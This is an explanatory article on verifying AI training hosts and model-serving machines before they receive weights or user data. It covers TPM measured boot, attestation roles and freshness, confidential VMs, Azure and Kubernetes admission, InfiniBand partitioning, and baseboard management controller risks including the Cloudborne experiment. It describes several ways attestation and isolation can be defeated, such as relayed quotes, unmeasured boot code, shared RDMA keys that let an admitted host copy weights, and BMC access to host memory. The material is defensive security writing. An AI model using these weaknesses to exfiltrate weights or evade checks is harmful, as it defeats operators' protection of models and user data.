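# Verifying AI training clusters and model-serving endpoints before they receive weights or data

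## How a machine can prove what it is and what it runs

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. An operator loads the weights onto a cluster of hosts, which are servers with their own processors, firmware and operating systems. Accelerators inside the hosts, usually GPUs, do most of the arithmetic. Users reach the finished model through a serving endpoint, which consists of the network service that accepts prompts and returns output and the machines behind it. Each of these machines handles weights, user data or both, so operators try to check a machine before trusting it. Most of their methods come from trusted computing, a field that covered laptops and routers long before GPUs.

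Encryption protects weights on a disk and prompts on a network cable, but a processor normally works on decrypted values, so both are readable in the machine's memory while in use. A counterfeit component may contain circuits or firmware that the buyer has not inspected. Somebody may have tampered with a genuine server on its way to the data centre or after it arrived. Even a machine that nobody has attacked can expose everything through a wrong setting. For example, a debugging interface left on gives whoever connects to it access to memory. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Diamond and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes technology supply chains as increasingly at risk of compromise and lists counterfeiting among the risks.

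### Four separate claims

An operator who calls a machine "verified" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A machine must first prove its identity, meaning which device it is. To make this possible, the manufacturer typically places a secret key inside a chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The practice guide from NIST (2022) applies the idea to deliveries. Vendors store information about the internal components of each laptop or server in the device itself, and the buyer validates it with commercial and open-source tools to confirm that the parts are genuine. But a genuine server can still run a malicious operating system, so separate evidence is needed for integrity, the claim about which code and settings the machine has loaded.

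Evidence of integrity collected at start-up describes the machine only as it was then. Supporting a claim about what state the machine is in now, and how long it has been in that state, is harder than it looks.

The remaining claim concerns location or custody, meaning where the machine is and who has physical access to it. A hash of the machine's firmware doesn't show its location. Custody still affects how far the other evidence can be trusted, because physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's protocols, published that document as RFC 9334, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from it. A checker may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and distrust the identical model in somebody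 else's building. *RATS Architecture* describes an administrative remedy, in which the owner keeps a list of its own devices' keys or runs a service that vouches only for those devices. The custody claim is then as reliable as the owner's records. Microsoft reports that cloud customers have asked for a way to verify a machine's location independently.

The technical part of this verification is usually called attestation, meaning signed evidence of a machine's identity and measured state that another party checks. The *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that writes many of the underlying specifications, defines attestation as a process that finds a device to be authentic, in a known configuration and running known software without unauthorised modification. That definition covers identity and integrity but not custody. It also leaves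 designers to solve the problem of timeliness, which the consortium lists among the open challenges.

A machine that passes identity and integrity checks may still not belong on the network. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The same holds for GPU servers, which are manufactured in large identical batches.

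### Roots of trust and the two kinds of boot

Checking a machine by means of the machine itself depends on a root of trust, a component that every later check assumes is working correctly. It is usually a chip holding a secret key or a piece of start-up code that nobody can rewrite. If the root of trust does not work correctly, no later measurement will reveal it, so buyers rely on certificates, evaluations by outside laboratories and the manufacturer's reputation. They also have to trust the factory, because someone who copies attestation keys during manufacture can forge evidence for as long as those keys are valid.

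A computer starts in stages, beginning with the root of trust. A small piece of permanent code starts the firmware, which starts a bootloader, which starts the operating system's kernel. Two mechanisms protect this sequence.

With secure boot, each stage of a machine's startup checks the next stage's digital signature against a list of approved signers and a list of revoked signatures, and stops the startup if the check fails. An outsider learns nothing directly from this check, because over the network a machine with secure boot turned off looks much like one with it turned on.

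Measured boot records what a machine loads but doesn't block any of it. Before handing over control, each stage computes a cryptographic hash of the next stage's code or configuration, called a measurement, and stores it somewhere safe. (A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.) Another party checks the record later and decides whether to trust the machine. Measured boot works well with secure boot, since the record can include the secure-boot settings. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes such a check in the Azure cloud. Before a host may touch customer workloads, a service confirms that secure boot is active and that the approved and revoked lists are the right ones.

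### The TPM and its registers

The "somewhere safe" is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component with its own memory that the main processor can access only through a fixed set of commands. It is often a separate chip on the motherboard. The specification is old but still updated; the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists a March 2026 version as the latest.

A TPM contains a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can read a PCR, and it can extend one, but there is no command that writes a chosen value into it. Extending means this calculation, where H is the hash function and || means placing two values end to end:

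`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)`

The calculation that updates the register involves no secret. 3mdeb (2020), a firmware company, published a script function that does it in ordinary software by joining the old value to the new hash and hashing the result. The protection comes from where the register is located and from the order of events.

For example, a machine might boot in three measured stages: firmware, bootloader and kernel. Their measurements are m1, m2 and m3, and the register starts at zero.

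- The permanent start-up code measures the firmware, extends the register and starts the firmware: P1 = H(0 || m1).
- The firmware does the same for the bootloader: P2 = H(P1 || m2).
- The bootloader does the same for the kernel: P3 = H(P2 || m3).

If an attacker has replaced the bootloader, the firmware, which is still genuine, measures the replacement before starting it and gets a different number, m2\*. The register becomes P2\* = H(P1 || m2\*). The attacker's code now has control, so it can load a doctored kernel and extend the register with m3, the hash of the genuine one. That gives H(P2\* || m3), which still differs from P3 because the hash includes P2\* instead of P2. To get back to P3, the attacker would need some value x for which H(P2\* || x) = P3. With a 256-bit hash, a blind search would take on the order of 2^256 attempts, which is out of reach for any computer. Restarting the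 machine clears the register, but the permanent code then runs first again and everything is measured afresh.

In the same example, the protection fails if the attacker can replace the permanent start-up code, because nothing measures that code before it runs. The attacker's code can send the TPM m1, m2 and m3 in the right order, producing the expected final value, while running any other software. Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM collects nothing itself and depends on another component to send it values, so the two have to be trusted or distrusted together. Platform makers also issue a certificate stating that a particular TPM is properly attached to a particular machine, because a genuine TPM wired to the wrong computer would accurately record and sign false inputs.

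To interpret P3, a checker needs the event log, which lists every measurement in order. The host keeps the log on ordinary storage because a TPM has little room. The log needs no protection of its own, because the checker repeats the extend calculation over its entries and compares the result with the register value the TPM has signed. If the log has been edited, the two values will not match.

A routine firmware update changes m1, and therefore P1, P2 and P3, so a healthy machine fails the comparison until somebody publishes the new approved values. Some operators avoid this by checking who signed the code instead of its exact hash. However, that check accepts an old, vulnerable release from a legitimate vendor unless the checker also tracks revoked versions.

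A TPM can also lock a secret to particular register values, so that only a machine that booted as expected can use it. The Trusted Computing Group calls this implicit attestation. The machine shows that it is in the right state by using the secret, without reporting anything. Most operators of large fleets need explicit attestation, in which the machine sends evidence to a checker, because they want to know why a machine failed.

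### Who checks whom

RFC 9334 divides explicit attestation into roles. It is an informational document rather than a binding standard and does not describe a particular protocol, but its terms fit nearly every system in use.

The attester is the machine being examined, and it produces evidence. The verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result, for example by admitting a host or sending it data. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches to the verifier for facts that the evidence alone cannot establish, such as that a certain signing key exists only inside genuine hardware. A reference value provider, often the same manufacturer, supplies the approved measurements (reference values) that the verifier compares with the reported ones.

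One company can hold several of these roles, and a cloud provider that attests its own servers may hold almost all of them. Separating the roles is still useful because it shows where an attacker could strike without touching the machine. Anyone who can edit the reference values, or the policy for applying them, can make an uncompromised verifier accept a bad machine. A relying party that never sees the evidence also has to trust the verifier's result. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a cautious relying party first have the verifier attest itself. Microsoft's Azure Attestation service offers something similar. It runs critical steps, including policy evaluation and the signing of results, in hardware-isolated memory. Microsoft documents how a customer can check this, although the full check still requires comparing one value with a figure that Microsoft supplies.

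A server also contains several attesters, which makes it what RFC 9334 calls a composite device. The RFC's example is a large router in which each slot produces its own evidence and a main slot collects and forwards it. In an AI host, the GPUs have their own firmware and keys (NVIDIA's produce separate signed evidence), and the small management computer on the motherboard may too. The TPM's register values describe the main boot path. They cover other components only to the extent that someone has arranged for those components' measurements to reach the TPM.

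### One exchange with a nonce

Suppose a host asks a key service for the key that decrypts a model's weights. The host is the attester and the key service is the relying party. A verifier that didn't check when evidence was produced would accept a recording of last month's good evidence, so the exchange begins with a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once.

1. The host sends its request. The key service obtains a nonce from the verifier and passes it to the host.
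2. The host asks its TPM for a quote, which is a signed statement containing the current register values and the nonce. The TPM signs it with an attestation key, a restricted key that will sign only statements the TPM has composed itself. Software on the host therefore cannot write its own quote and have the TPM sign it.
3. The host sends the quote, the event log and the certificate for the attestation key to the key service, which forwards them unread to the verifier.
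4. The verifier checks that the certificate leads back to a manufacturer it trusts, that the signature is valid and that the nonce is the one it issued. It recalculates the register values from the log and compares the entries with its reference values.
5. The verifier signs a result. The key service applies its own policy to that result (is this one of our machines? is it assigned to this model?) and releases the key or refuses.

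A compromised host could try to pass this check by forwarding the nonce to a healthy machine and presenting that machine's signed quote as its own. The quote would be genuine but would describe the wrong computer. The usual defence is to include in the quote a public key whose private half exists only inside the measured environment. The verifier then encrypts its reply to that key, so only the healthy machine can read it.

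The nonce proves only that the signature is recent. The signed measurements may be much older, and with a TPM they generally are, since they date from the last boot. If a verifier sends its nonce at noon, allows ten seconds and appraises the evidence after four, the check passes even if the host started forty days ago and the measurement of its kernel is equally old. Birkholz and colleagues give a fuller test, which adds the time since the nonce was sent to the interval between taking the measurement and producing the evidence, then compares the sum with the limit. The attester reports that interval, so the test helps only if the verifier has grounds to believe the reported figure.

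The time-of-check gap is the interval after a check in which a machine may change undetected. An intruder who exploits a bug in a running kernel changes memory but not the boot registers, so the host answers every later nonce with the same correct values. Repeated checks do catch a machine that has restarted into different software, and Azure periodically collects measurements from some of its virtual machines to monitor boot integrity. More frequent quotes do very little against an intruder who never restarts the machine. Defending against such an intruder requires measuring the software while it runs or having a policy that forces restarts.

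RFC 9334 describes three ways to establish freshness, one of which is nonces. Signed timestamps save a round trip, but they require a clock that the verifier can trust, and many isolated environments can only read a clock that is outside their protection. The third method is to broadcast a changing identifier to all parties at intervals. The verifier then does not have to remember a nonce for each machine, but an attacker who can delay the broadcast can pass off old evidence as new.

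### Passports and background checks

In the exchange above, the relying party received the evidence and sent it to the verifier for appraisal, which RFC 9334 calls the background-check model. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier itself, receives a signed result and presents that result to any number of relying parties.

A passport suits a large fleet because the verifier checks each machine's evidence once and relying parties need to understand only one simple format. A machine can also keep using its passport during a short verifier outage. But a machine compromised after receiving a passport can keep using it until it expires, so the passport's lifetime adds to the time-of-check gap. A background check can be as recent as the request, but an unreachable verifier halts every request, and the relying party handles the raw evidence. That evidence lists exact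 firmware versions, which can help an attacker find a machine with a known flaw.

Azure's confidential virtual machines use something similar to the passport model. When a machine starts, the attestation service examines a report on its firmware and issues a token, which a key store requires before it releases the machine's disk keys. A device may also use the passport model for one purpose and the background-check model for another.

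### What a trusted execution environment adds

Measured boot can show that a host started the approved operating system, but it does not stop that operating system, or an administrator logged into it, from reading the weights and prompts in memory. This exposure may be acceptable to an operator who worries about outsiders, but it is the main concern for a customer who rents the host from someone else.

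A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the rest of the machine, including its administrator, is not supposed to read or alter. The most important form for AI is the confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. Intel's guide to its Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) describes one version, in which the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and isolates it from the hypervisor, the host software that starts and schedules virtual machines and can ordinarily inspect them.

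On a TDX machine, the virtual machine requests a report from the hardware, and processor instructions carry out every security-critical step in producing it. The report contains measurements of the virtual machine and a field for data that the virtual machine supplies. A small isolated program on the same host confirms that the report was produced on that host and signs it with a key whose certificate chain ends at Intel. The verifier can then check that the signature comes from a genuine Intel processor, that the protective firmware is recent enough, that the measurements match expectations, and that the data field contains the right nonce or public key.

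The verifier therefore no longer has to trust the host's operating system, its hypervisor, or the staff who run them. It must still trust Intel, and it must trust the code inside the virtual machine, which can leak everything through a bug or by design. A program that writes prompts to a log file, for example, can still pass attestation. The verifier also needs data from Intel, including lists of revoked certificates, which Intel sets to expire thirty days after download. A verifier that refreshes this data only at the deadline may accept a processor for weeks after Intel has revoked it.

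The isolation also depends on the hardware being physically secure. Attackers with physical access have broken the isolation, most visibly in the TEE.fail attacks, which produced forged attestations. Secure custody of the hardware is therefore still necessary, even though cryptography had seemed to remove the need for it.

### Attestation and scanning

Many operators also scan their machines, and a clean scan is easily mistaken for an attestation. A scanner looks for known faults, such as outdated packages, open ports, weak passwords and files that match known malware. Attestation compares the machine with a known-good list and rejects anything that differs, including changes made by an attack that nobody has seen before.

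A scanner running on the host gets its list of files and processes from the operating system, which can return false information if it is compromised. A scanner on the network can examine only what the machine exposes to it. Attestation gets its information from a root of trust below the operating system, but it covers far less, often no more than hashes of start-up code and a few settings.

Neither attestation nor vulnerability scanning can replace the other. If the approved kernel has a serious vulnerability, every host running it will still pass attestation, but a scanner with an up-to-date list of vulnerabilities will flag them all. In a well-run fleet, once a scan shows that a version is dangerous, the operator withdraws its reference value, and machines that still run it begin to fail attestation.

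### Three gates

An operator can demand these checks at three points, and RFC 9334 happens to have a use case for each.

The first gate is joining the cluster. The relying party here is network equipment, or the service that controls it, and refusing a machine access until it meets set conditions is called network admission control. Identity and ownership matter a great deal at this gate, because an admitted machine can start communicating with the machines around it.

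At the second gate, a machine receives the key to the weights. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that ships an encrypted model inside its devices and releases the key only after attestation. The manufacturer treats the device's buyer as a possible attacker. An AI developer that places its weights in another company's data centre is in much the same position. A mistake at this gate is permanent, because the developer can't recall a key from a machine that has copied it, even if the machine fails a later check.

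The third gate controls the release of user data. People send prompts all day to machines they don't own and have never seen, and the proof may be needed by a program on a user's phone. That program has a fraction of a second to decide and no inventory of servers to consult. The user may also want protection from the company that runs the endpoint.

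## How Azure admits hosts to its fleet

Microsoft applies the first gate, admission to the cluster, to millions of servers in its Azure cloud. Thousands more arrive every day, according to Microsoft, and thousands go through a reboot, a repair or an operating-system refresh. Every host has to pass a check before it takes customers' work, and the check has to catch mistakes made during repairs as well as attacks.

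### From power-on to credentials

A new server in an Azure cluster starts with measured boot and uses the resulting event log to send a compliance statement to the Host Attestation Service. Microsoft runs this service in each cluster, in a locked-down environment alongside the other gatekeeper services involved in starting a host. A public key infrastructure, which issues and checks certificates, confirms where the attestation request came from.

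The service compares the statement with an attestation policy, which is Microsoft's definition of a secure state. Microsoft gives examples of the measurements involved but not the full list.

- Besides confirming that secure boot is on and that its lists of approved and revoked signers are correct, the service checks the keys that control who may edit those lists. An attacker with an editing key could add a malicious signer and leave secure boot switched on.
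- Production machines must start with every kind of debugging disabled.
- A code-integrity policy must define which drivers and other programs may run with kernel access. Secure boot covers only the start-up sequence, and this policy continues the signature checks afterwards. A violation alerts Microsoft's incident-response team.

If the statement satisfies the policy, the service sends the host an identity and a set of credentials sealed to that host. Sealing uses the TPM to lock a secret to particular register values, so someone who intercepts the reply can't use the credentials, and neither can the host if it restarts into different software. The host uses the unsealed credentials to obtain further permissions in steps, so passing attestation doesn't grant them all at once.

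The credentials resemble a passport in RFC 9334's sense, so an intruder who later breaks into the running kernel may be able to use them until they expire. Microsoft's article doesn't give their lifetime.

If the factory left a debugging interface on, the boot log records the setting, attestation fails, and Azure blocks all communication to and from the host. The failure also opens an incident, and staff look for the root cause and signs of compromise before they repair the host and retry attestation. Wiping every refused host and retrying immediately would return most of them to service sooner, but it could destroy evidence of an attack that had reached other servers from the same factory batch.

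Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* (2025) describes Azure Boost, a separate controller that manages a server's access to Azure and admits only systems with an approved security configuration. Microsoft's software for managing the server runs on this controller, while customers' workloads run on the main processor. A hardware barrier therefore still protects the management software if a customer takes over the main processor.

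Microsoft writes the admission policy, runs the verifier and acts on the result. A successful check gives Microsoft good evidence that a host started in an approved configuration. Customers have to rely on Microsoft for that assurance, because the published design of the Host Attestation Service includes no step for customers to examine the evidence.

Companies that run their own servers with Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtualisation software, can run a similar check themselves. According to Microsoft's *Explore TPM-trusted attestation*, whenever a user starts a virtual machine, the host sends its TPM's unique key and its boot log to a guardian service, which looks for the key on a list of authorised hosts. Checking a host each time a virtual machine starts gives a more recent result than checking only when the host joins the fleet, although the log still dates from the host's last boot.

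### The switch port as a gate

Blocking a refused host's communication is a form of network admission control, which office networks used long before AI clusters existed. Ethernet networks usually do this with the IEEE 802.1X standard. When someone plugs in a machine, the switch port at first carries only authentication messages, which the switch relays to an authentication server. The machine presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. If the server accepts the proof, the switch opens the port. The server may also assign the machine to a virtual network (VLAN). VLANs divide one physical network into several that cannot communicate directly.

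Either the manufacturer or the owner can issue the certificate. A companion standard, IEEE 802.1AR, defines both kinds of device identity, or DevID. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the machine is genuine, and the owner's shows that it belongs to this fleet, so a cluster operator generally wants the owner's certificate. Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* pairs DevID with a platform certificate, which covers the machine's provenance.

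A successful 802.1X exchange proves that something at the other end of the cable can use the right key. If the key is an ordinary file on disk, a thief can copy it to another machine. Keeping the key in a TPM prevents that, but somebody with access to the cable can still place a device between the host and the switch and send traffic through the port once the host has authenticated. Operators can prevent this by encrypting and authenticating every frame on the link. The exchange still provides no evidence of what software the machine has started.

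To check a machine's software, the operator has to let it communicate a little before trusting it, which a quarantine network allows. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes such a network in Bolted, a system for a cloud that rents out whole physical servers. Bolted keeps unused servers in a "free" pool. When a customer requests one, Bolted moves it to an "airlock" network where it can reach only the services that install and attest its software. A server that passes joins the customer's network, and one that fails goes to a "rejected" pool, isolated from the rest of the cloud. Servers in the airlock also cannot reach one another, because an infected server could otherwise infect the healthy ones.

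The prototype needed about three minutes to allocate and provision a server, and attestation added roughly a quarter to the provisioning time. The delay is small for a machine that will run for days, but the test cluster had only sixteen servers and emulated their TPMs in software.

Bolted also changes whom the customer has to trust, because the customer can run the verifier, which Azure's design reserves for Microsoft. The provider keeps control of the switches through an isolation program of about 3,000 lines, short enough for an outsider to read. The provider also publishes which TPM key belongs to which server, so the customer can confirm that the attested machine is the one it reserved. The customer still depends on the provider for physical security and availability. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues also had no standard way to attest the firmware of peripherals such as GPUs and network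 cards, so malware hidden there could have passed through the airlock.

### What a Kubernetes join proves

Many AI clusters use Kubernetes, an open-source system that distributes programs across a group of hosts, called nodes. A set of management services called the control plane assigns programs to nodes. The default procedure for adding a node with Kubernetes' *kubeadm join* command uses a bootstrap token, a short shared secret that the administrator pastes into the command on the new machine.

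1. The machine contacts the control plane and downloads the cluster's details. It compares the control plane's public key with a hash in the pasted command, so that an impostor can't recruit it.
2. The machine creates its own key pair and requests a certificate, using the token to authenticate the request.
3. The control plane approves the request automatically and issues the certificate.
4. The control plane now treats the machine as a valid node and starts assigning work to it.

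The join proves that someone had the token and could reach the control plane over the network. It doesn't identify the machine or show what it runs. An attacker who finds the token in a setup script can join a laptop to the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *TLS bootstrapping*, one token may serve every node. The resulting certificate lasts a year by default, and an operator can have renewals approved automatically. The node renews with its existing certificate instead of a token, so one join can give access long after the token is gone.

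The default protects a new node from a false cluster better than it protects the cluster from a false node, because the hash in the first step identifies a specific control plane but the token does not identify a specific node.

An administrator can turn off automatic approval so that a person must approve each join. That person sees only the request and the name of the token behind it, and after a few hundred requests most people would probably approve every one. Kubernetes also lets an outside program approve certificates. This is a natural place to add attestation, because the program can require TPM evidence before the machine gets its certificate.

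### Tying a node to its TPM

SPIFFE is an open standard for giving machines and programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a SPIRE server authenticates each node before issuing identities to the programs on it. How much this proves depends on the plug-in. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists one plug-in that accepts a join token, which proves about as much as a Kubernetes token does, and another that requires a TPM holding a DevID certificate. Two companies that both report using SPIRE for node identity can therefore have very different evidence about their nodes.

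With the DevID method, the node proves that it controls a private key and that the key is inside one specific TPM. SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity*, documentation from an identity software vendor, describes a challenge that a node cannot pass by using a software emulator or a copied key. The owner must first issue a certificate to every host. SPIRL's *TPM Endorsement Key* describes an alternative that uses the key installed by the TPM manufacturer. The owner doesn't have to prepare each host, but this method identifies only the chip. For a fleet, issuing certificates is usually worth the extra work because they can record that the machine belongs to the fleet.

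The server that issues the identities needs protection too, since whoever controls it can create any identity in its domain. SPIFFE's deployment guide *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) describes installing TPM attestation software on the SPIRE servers and on every node that runs workloads.

The two TPM methods that SPIRL describes don't show which software the host has booted. Keylime, an open-source attestation system that began at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, adds that evidence. An agent on the host collects quotes from the TPM, and a verifier elsewhere checks them against a policy. Keylime is useful as a gate because, according to SUSE's documentation, it can deliver encrypted keys or certificates only to verified nodes and trigger scripts when a machine fails verification.

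Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge*, used Keylime to control which devices can join a Kubernetes cluster. They focused on small computers in places where an attacker can physically reach the hardware. The administrator first registers the device's TPM certificate and its approved boot state. When the device makes contact, a controller creates Kubernetes credentials for it and sends them in encrypted form with half of the decryption key. The verifier holds the other half and releases it only after the boot evidence passes, so the device has the credentials on disk but cannot read them until then.

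In the tests, attestation added about 10 seconds to start-up, bringing the average enrolment time to about 21 seconds. When the researchers booted the device with an unknown kernel, the verifier reported the failure within 7 seconds, and the device never received usable credentials. The verifier also repeats the check after a node has joined, and if the node fails, the controller withdraws its permissions. The tests show that the method works, but they ran on one laptop and a cluster with a single worker, so they don't show how it behaves when thousands of nodes restart together.

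Keylime can also monitor a machine after boot through Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes programs and files as the system opens them. This narrows the time-of-check gap but doesn't close it. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on attesting client applications, reports that Ruffin and colleagues found five vulnerabilities that let attackers evade IMA-based detection. Keylime's *Attestation Security* warns that the security of any attestation service depends heavily on the particular deployment.

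### Why admission matters more in training

An office laptop that gets past admission control still faces passwords and firewalls on most of the servers it tries to reach, but a host that joins a training job may face few further barriers. Training splits one computation across many hosts, which exchange results at every step, so the job stalls if they can't send each other large amounts of data quickly. Operators connect them with a dedicated network, either InfiniBand or high-speed Ethernet.

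These fabrics use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving the other machine's operating system. A firewall in that operating system therefore cannot filter the traffic. The receiving machine allows access only to memory regions it has registered, and a requester must supply the right key for each region. But these keys are short numbers that normally cross the fabric unencrypted, and the hosts in a job routinely share them.

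A malicious host can therefore copy or corrupt the model by taking part in training. In one common arrangement, each of 2,000 hosts stores a two-thousandth of the model's weights and fetches the rest layer by layer as it needs them. Each host thus receives the whole model during a single training step and can copy it. A host can also return false results, which the other hosts will average into the model unless a separate check catches them.

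Operators divide an InfiniBand fabric with partition keys. A program called the subnet manager gives each port a table of these keys, and each ordinary data packet carries one. Fifteen of the key's 16 bits identify the partition, and the other marks the port as a full or limited member. Two ports can communicate if their partition numbers match and at least one port is a full member. For example, an operator can make a storage server a full member and its clients limited members, so that the clients can reach the server but not each other.

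Partitioning works well for keeping two customers' jobs apart. It provides almost no protection within a training job, because the hosts need full membership to exchange data with one another. A compromised host in the partition can therefore reach everything a healthy one can.

Despite its name, a partition key is a label rather than a secret. It travels unencrypted, and nothing cryptographic ties it to the sender. A network card with unaltered firmware uses only the keys in its table, but one with altered firmware might use others, so operators should have the switches check the keys as well. The subnet manager is another weak point, since whoever controls it can move any port into any partition. A separate management key protects the port settings, but not if the operator leaves it at zero.

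Partitioning also doesn't depend on a host's measured state. InfiniBand doesn't use 802.1X, so refusing a host on the Ethernet management network doesn't automatically block it from the fabric. The operator has to connect the two systems so that the subnet manager adds a host's port to the job's partition only after the host passes attestation, and removes the port if the host later fails. Ethernet fabrics use VLANs or similar labels instead of partition keys, and the operator has to tie these to attestation in the same way.

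Encrypting the traffic between hosts would help against eavesdroppers and forged packets. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues found that encryption cut throughput between two servers on their 10-gigabit network nearly in half, even with hardware acceleration in the processor. Specialised network cards can reduce this loss. But encryption does not protect against a host that has been admitted to the job, because that host has the keys.

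### Two thousand hosts and a stale list

A strict gate also rejects healthy machines if they receive an update before the verifier receives the new reference values. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* warns of such failures after any kernel or system update, and *PRA-TLS* reports that Ruffin and colleagues observed them in experiments.

A hypothetical cluster has 2,000 identical hosts with eight GPUs each. Overnight, the firmware team installs an update that takes effect when a host restarts. At 9 a.m. the operator begins restarting 250 hosts an hour. The verifier should have received the new reference values before the restarts began, but they arrive at 3 p.m., just before the seventh batch. Two hosts in the earlier batches contain an attacker's firmware, which survived the update.

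By three o'clock, six batches have restarted on the new firmware and the verifier has refused all 1,500 hosts in them. Of these, 1,498 are healthy, so about 0.13% of the refusals indicate an attack. The 500 hosts that have not restarted still pass because they are running the old firmware. If the update fixed a security flaw, every host the verifier now accepts is still vulnerable.

The first batch waits six hours, the next five, and so on down to one. The waits total 5,250 host-hours, or 42,000 GPU-hours, and a job that needs the whole cluster can't run in the meantime. If the operator followed Azure's rule and investigated each failure before readmitting the host, at half an hour per host, the work would take one person 750 hours, or nearly nineteen working weeks.

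By noon, somebody will propose loosening the policy. The quickest way is to log failures but admit every host, including the two compromised ones. Removing the firmware measurement from the policy also admits them, and this change tends to last longer because nothing breaks afterwards to remind anyone to restore the measurement. A more careful-looking option is to copy the new value from a refused host into the policy, but this approves the attacker's firmware if the operator happens to choose one of the two compromised hosts.

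A better response is to sort the refused hosts by the measurement that failed. In this example, 1,498 hosts report the same new value, so the operator can identify the two compromised hosts in minutes. The operator still has to compare the shared value with one calculated independently from the vendor's signed release before approving it, since an attacker who had tampered with the update package would produce 1,500 identical bad measurements.

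Policy design can reduce the number of such days. Keylime's documentation calls it infeasible to collect fixed register values across larger deployments, and the alternative is a policy that examines individual entries in the boot log. Azure's published examples mostly concern settings and lists of signers, which change less often than firmware. However, each addition to the list of revoked signatures changes the list's digest, and the service needs the new digest before the hosts report it.

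The operator first calculates the new value from the vendor's release, then adds it to the policy beside the old one, and only then updates perhaps twenty hosts as a trial. If the value is missing or wrong, the gate rejects twenty hosts instead of 1,500. Once the whole fleet has restarted, the operator has to remove the old value. This step is easy to forget because every host passes without it, but until it is done, an attacker can put a host back on the old, vulnerable firmware and still get it admitted.

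## Server management controllers and the firmware that host checks miss

A host's boot log can match every reference value while a second computer on the same motherboard runs an intruder's code. Nearly every server has such a computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), so that administrators can manage the machine remotely. It has its own processor, memory, flash chip and operating system. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) says that a single BMC login gives access to the host's screen, keyboard, serial console, power switch and firmware updates. The login also lets an administrator attach a disk image over the network and start the host from it.

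The baseboard management controller (BMC) starts as soon as the server has mains power, before any of the host's firmware runs, and keeps running after the host shuts down. Some boards give it a separate management port. On others it shares the host's port, so firewall rules written for the server also control access to the BMC. NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 servers rely on BMCs, warns that an intruder in one can persist in ways that are difficult or impossible to detect.

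### Outside the boot chain

Measured boot does not normally record the BMC's firmware. The BMC starts before the host, from a flash chip that the host's boot chain never reads, so the TPM's registers usually hold the same values whatever the BMC is running. Reinstalling the operating system changes only the host's disk, so neither reinstalling it nor replacing the disk removes malicious firmware from the BMC's flash.

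A compromised BMC can also undermine the host's evidence. Many BMCs can write to the chip that stores the host's firmware because they install its updates. An attacker with that access may be able to replace the host's first start-up code, which measured boot relies on without checking. Some processors prevent this by checking the first block of firmware against a key fixed in the silicon. Intel's version is Boot Guard, which is listed in the feature table of Supermicro's *Security Center*.

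An intruder who controls the BMC may be able to copy model weights out of host memory without touching the boot sequence, depending on the board and how the operator has set it up. Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, describes the BMC as more privileged than the host, with continual access to the host's memory, but Moore's account is more qualified. HPE's iLO 4 controller can read and write a 16-megabyte window of host memory without the host's operating system noticing. On Supermicro boards, an attacker first has to change protection settings and restart the host, and the host's configuration can still block the access.

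On some server designs, software with administrator rights on the host can also control the baseboard management controller (BMC). It can create BMC accounts or change BMC passwords without logging in, because the internal channel between the host and the BMC has no authentication. Moore notes that providers of rented physical servers disable this channel.

### Cloudborne

Providers that rent out whole ("bare-metal") servers have good reason to worry, because they give each customer administrator rights on a machine and later pass the same machine to somebody else. Eclypsium tested what survives that handover in IBM's SoftLayer cloud and published the results in February 2019 under the name Cloudborne.

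The researchers rented a server with a Supermicro board, recorded its serial numbers and confirmed that the BMC had the latest firmware, version 3.72. They flipped one bit in the firmware image, inside a comment in a text file, and installed the altered image. They also created an extra BMC account with administrator access. Then they returned the server and rented machines from a different customer account until they got the same one back.

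IBM's reclamation process removed the extra account but left the altered firmware in place. It also left the BMC's logs, which could show a new customer what the previous one had been doing. The BMC's root password was unchanged, so a former customer who knew it could more easily take over the machine later.

The experiment shows that a changed image persists, but the alteration was deliberately harmless, so it doesn't show that anybody had planted a working implant. Eclypsium chose a data centre with few servers of that type so that it could get the same one back. An attacker pursuing a particular company couldn't count on that company renting the server next, but one who would accept any victim could return the server and wait.

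Eclypsium first wrote to IBM on 6 September 2018. IBM published its response on 25 February 2019, the day before Eclypsium's article, and rated the problem as low severity. The Register (2019) reported that IBM had found no sign of malicious use and that its new procedure erased all BMC logs and generated new passwords. IBM also said it was rewriting the BMCs' firmware. Eclypsium accepted that a BMC is weak hardware compared with its host but argued that the rating should reflect what the BMC controls. It proposed 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale.

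According to Tech Monitor, Eclypsium said it still had unauthorised access to IBM's bare-metal servers on the morning of 26 February, despite the reported reflashing. Both companies could be right if IBM reflashed each server only when it next changed hands, but their published statements don't settle the matter.

### Three rounds of fixes at Supermicro

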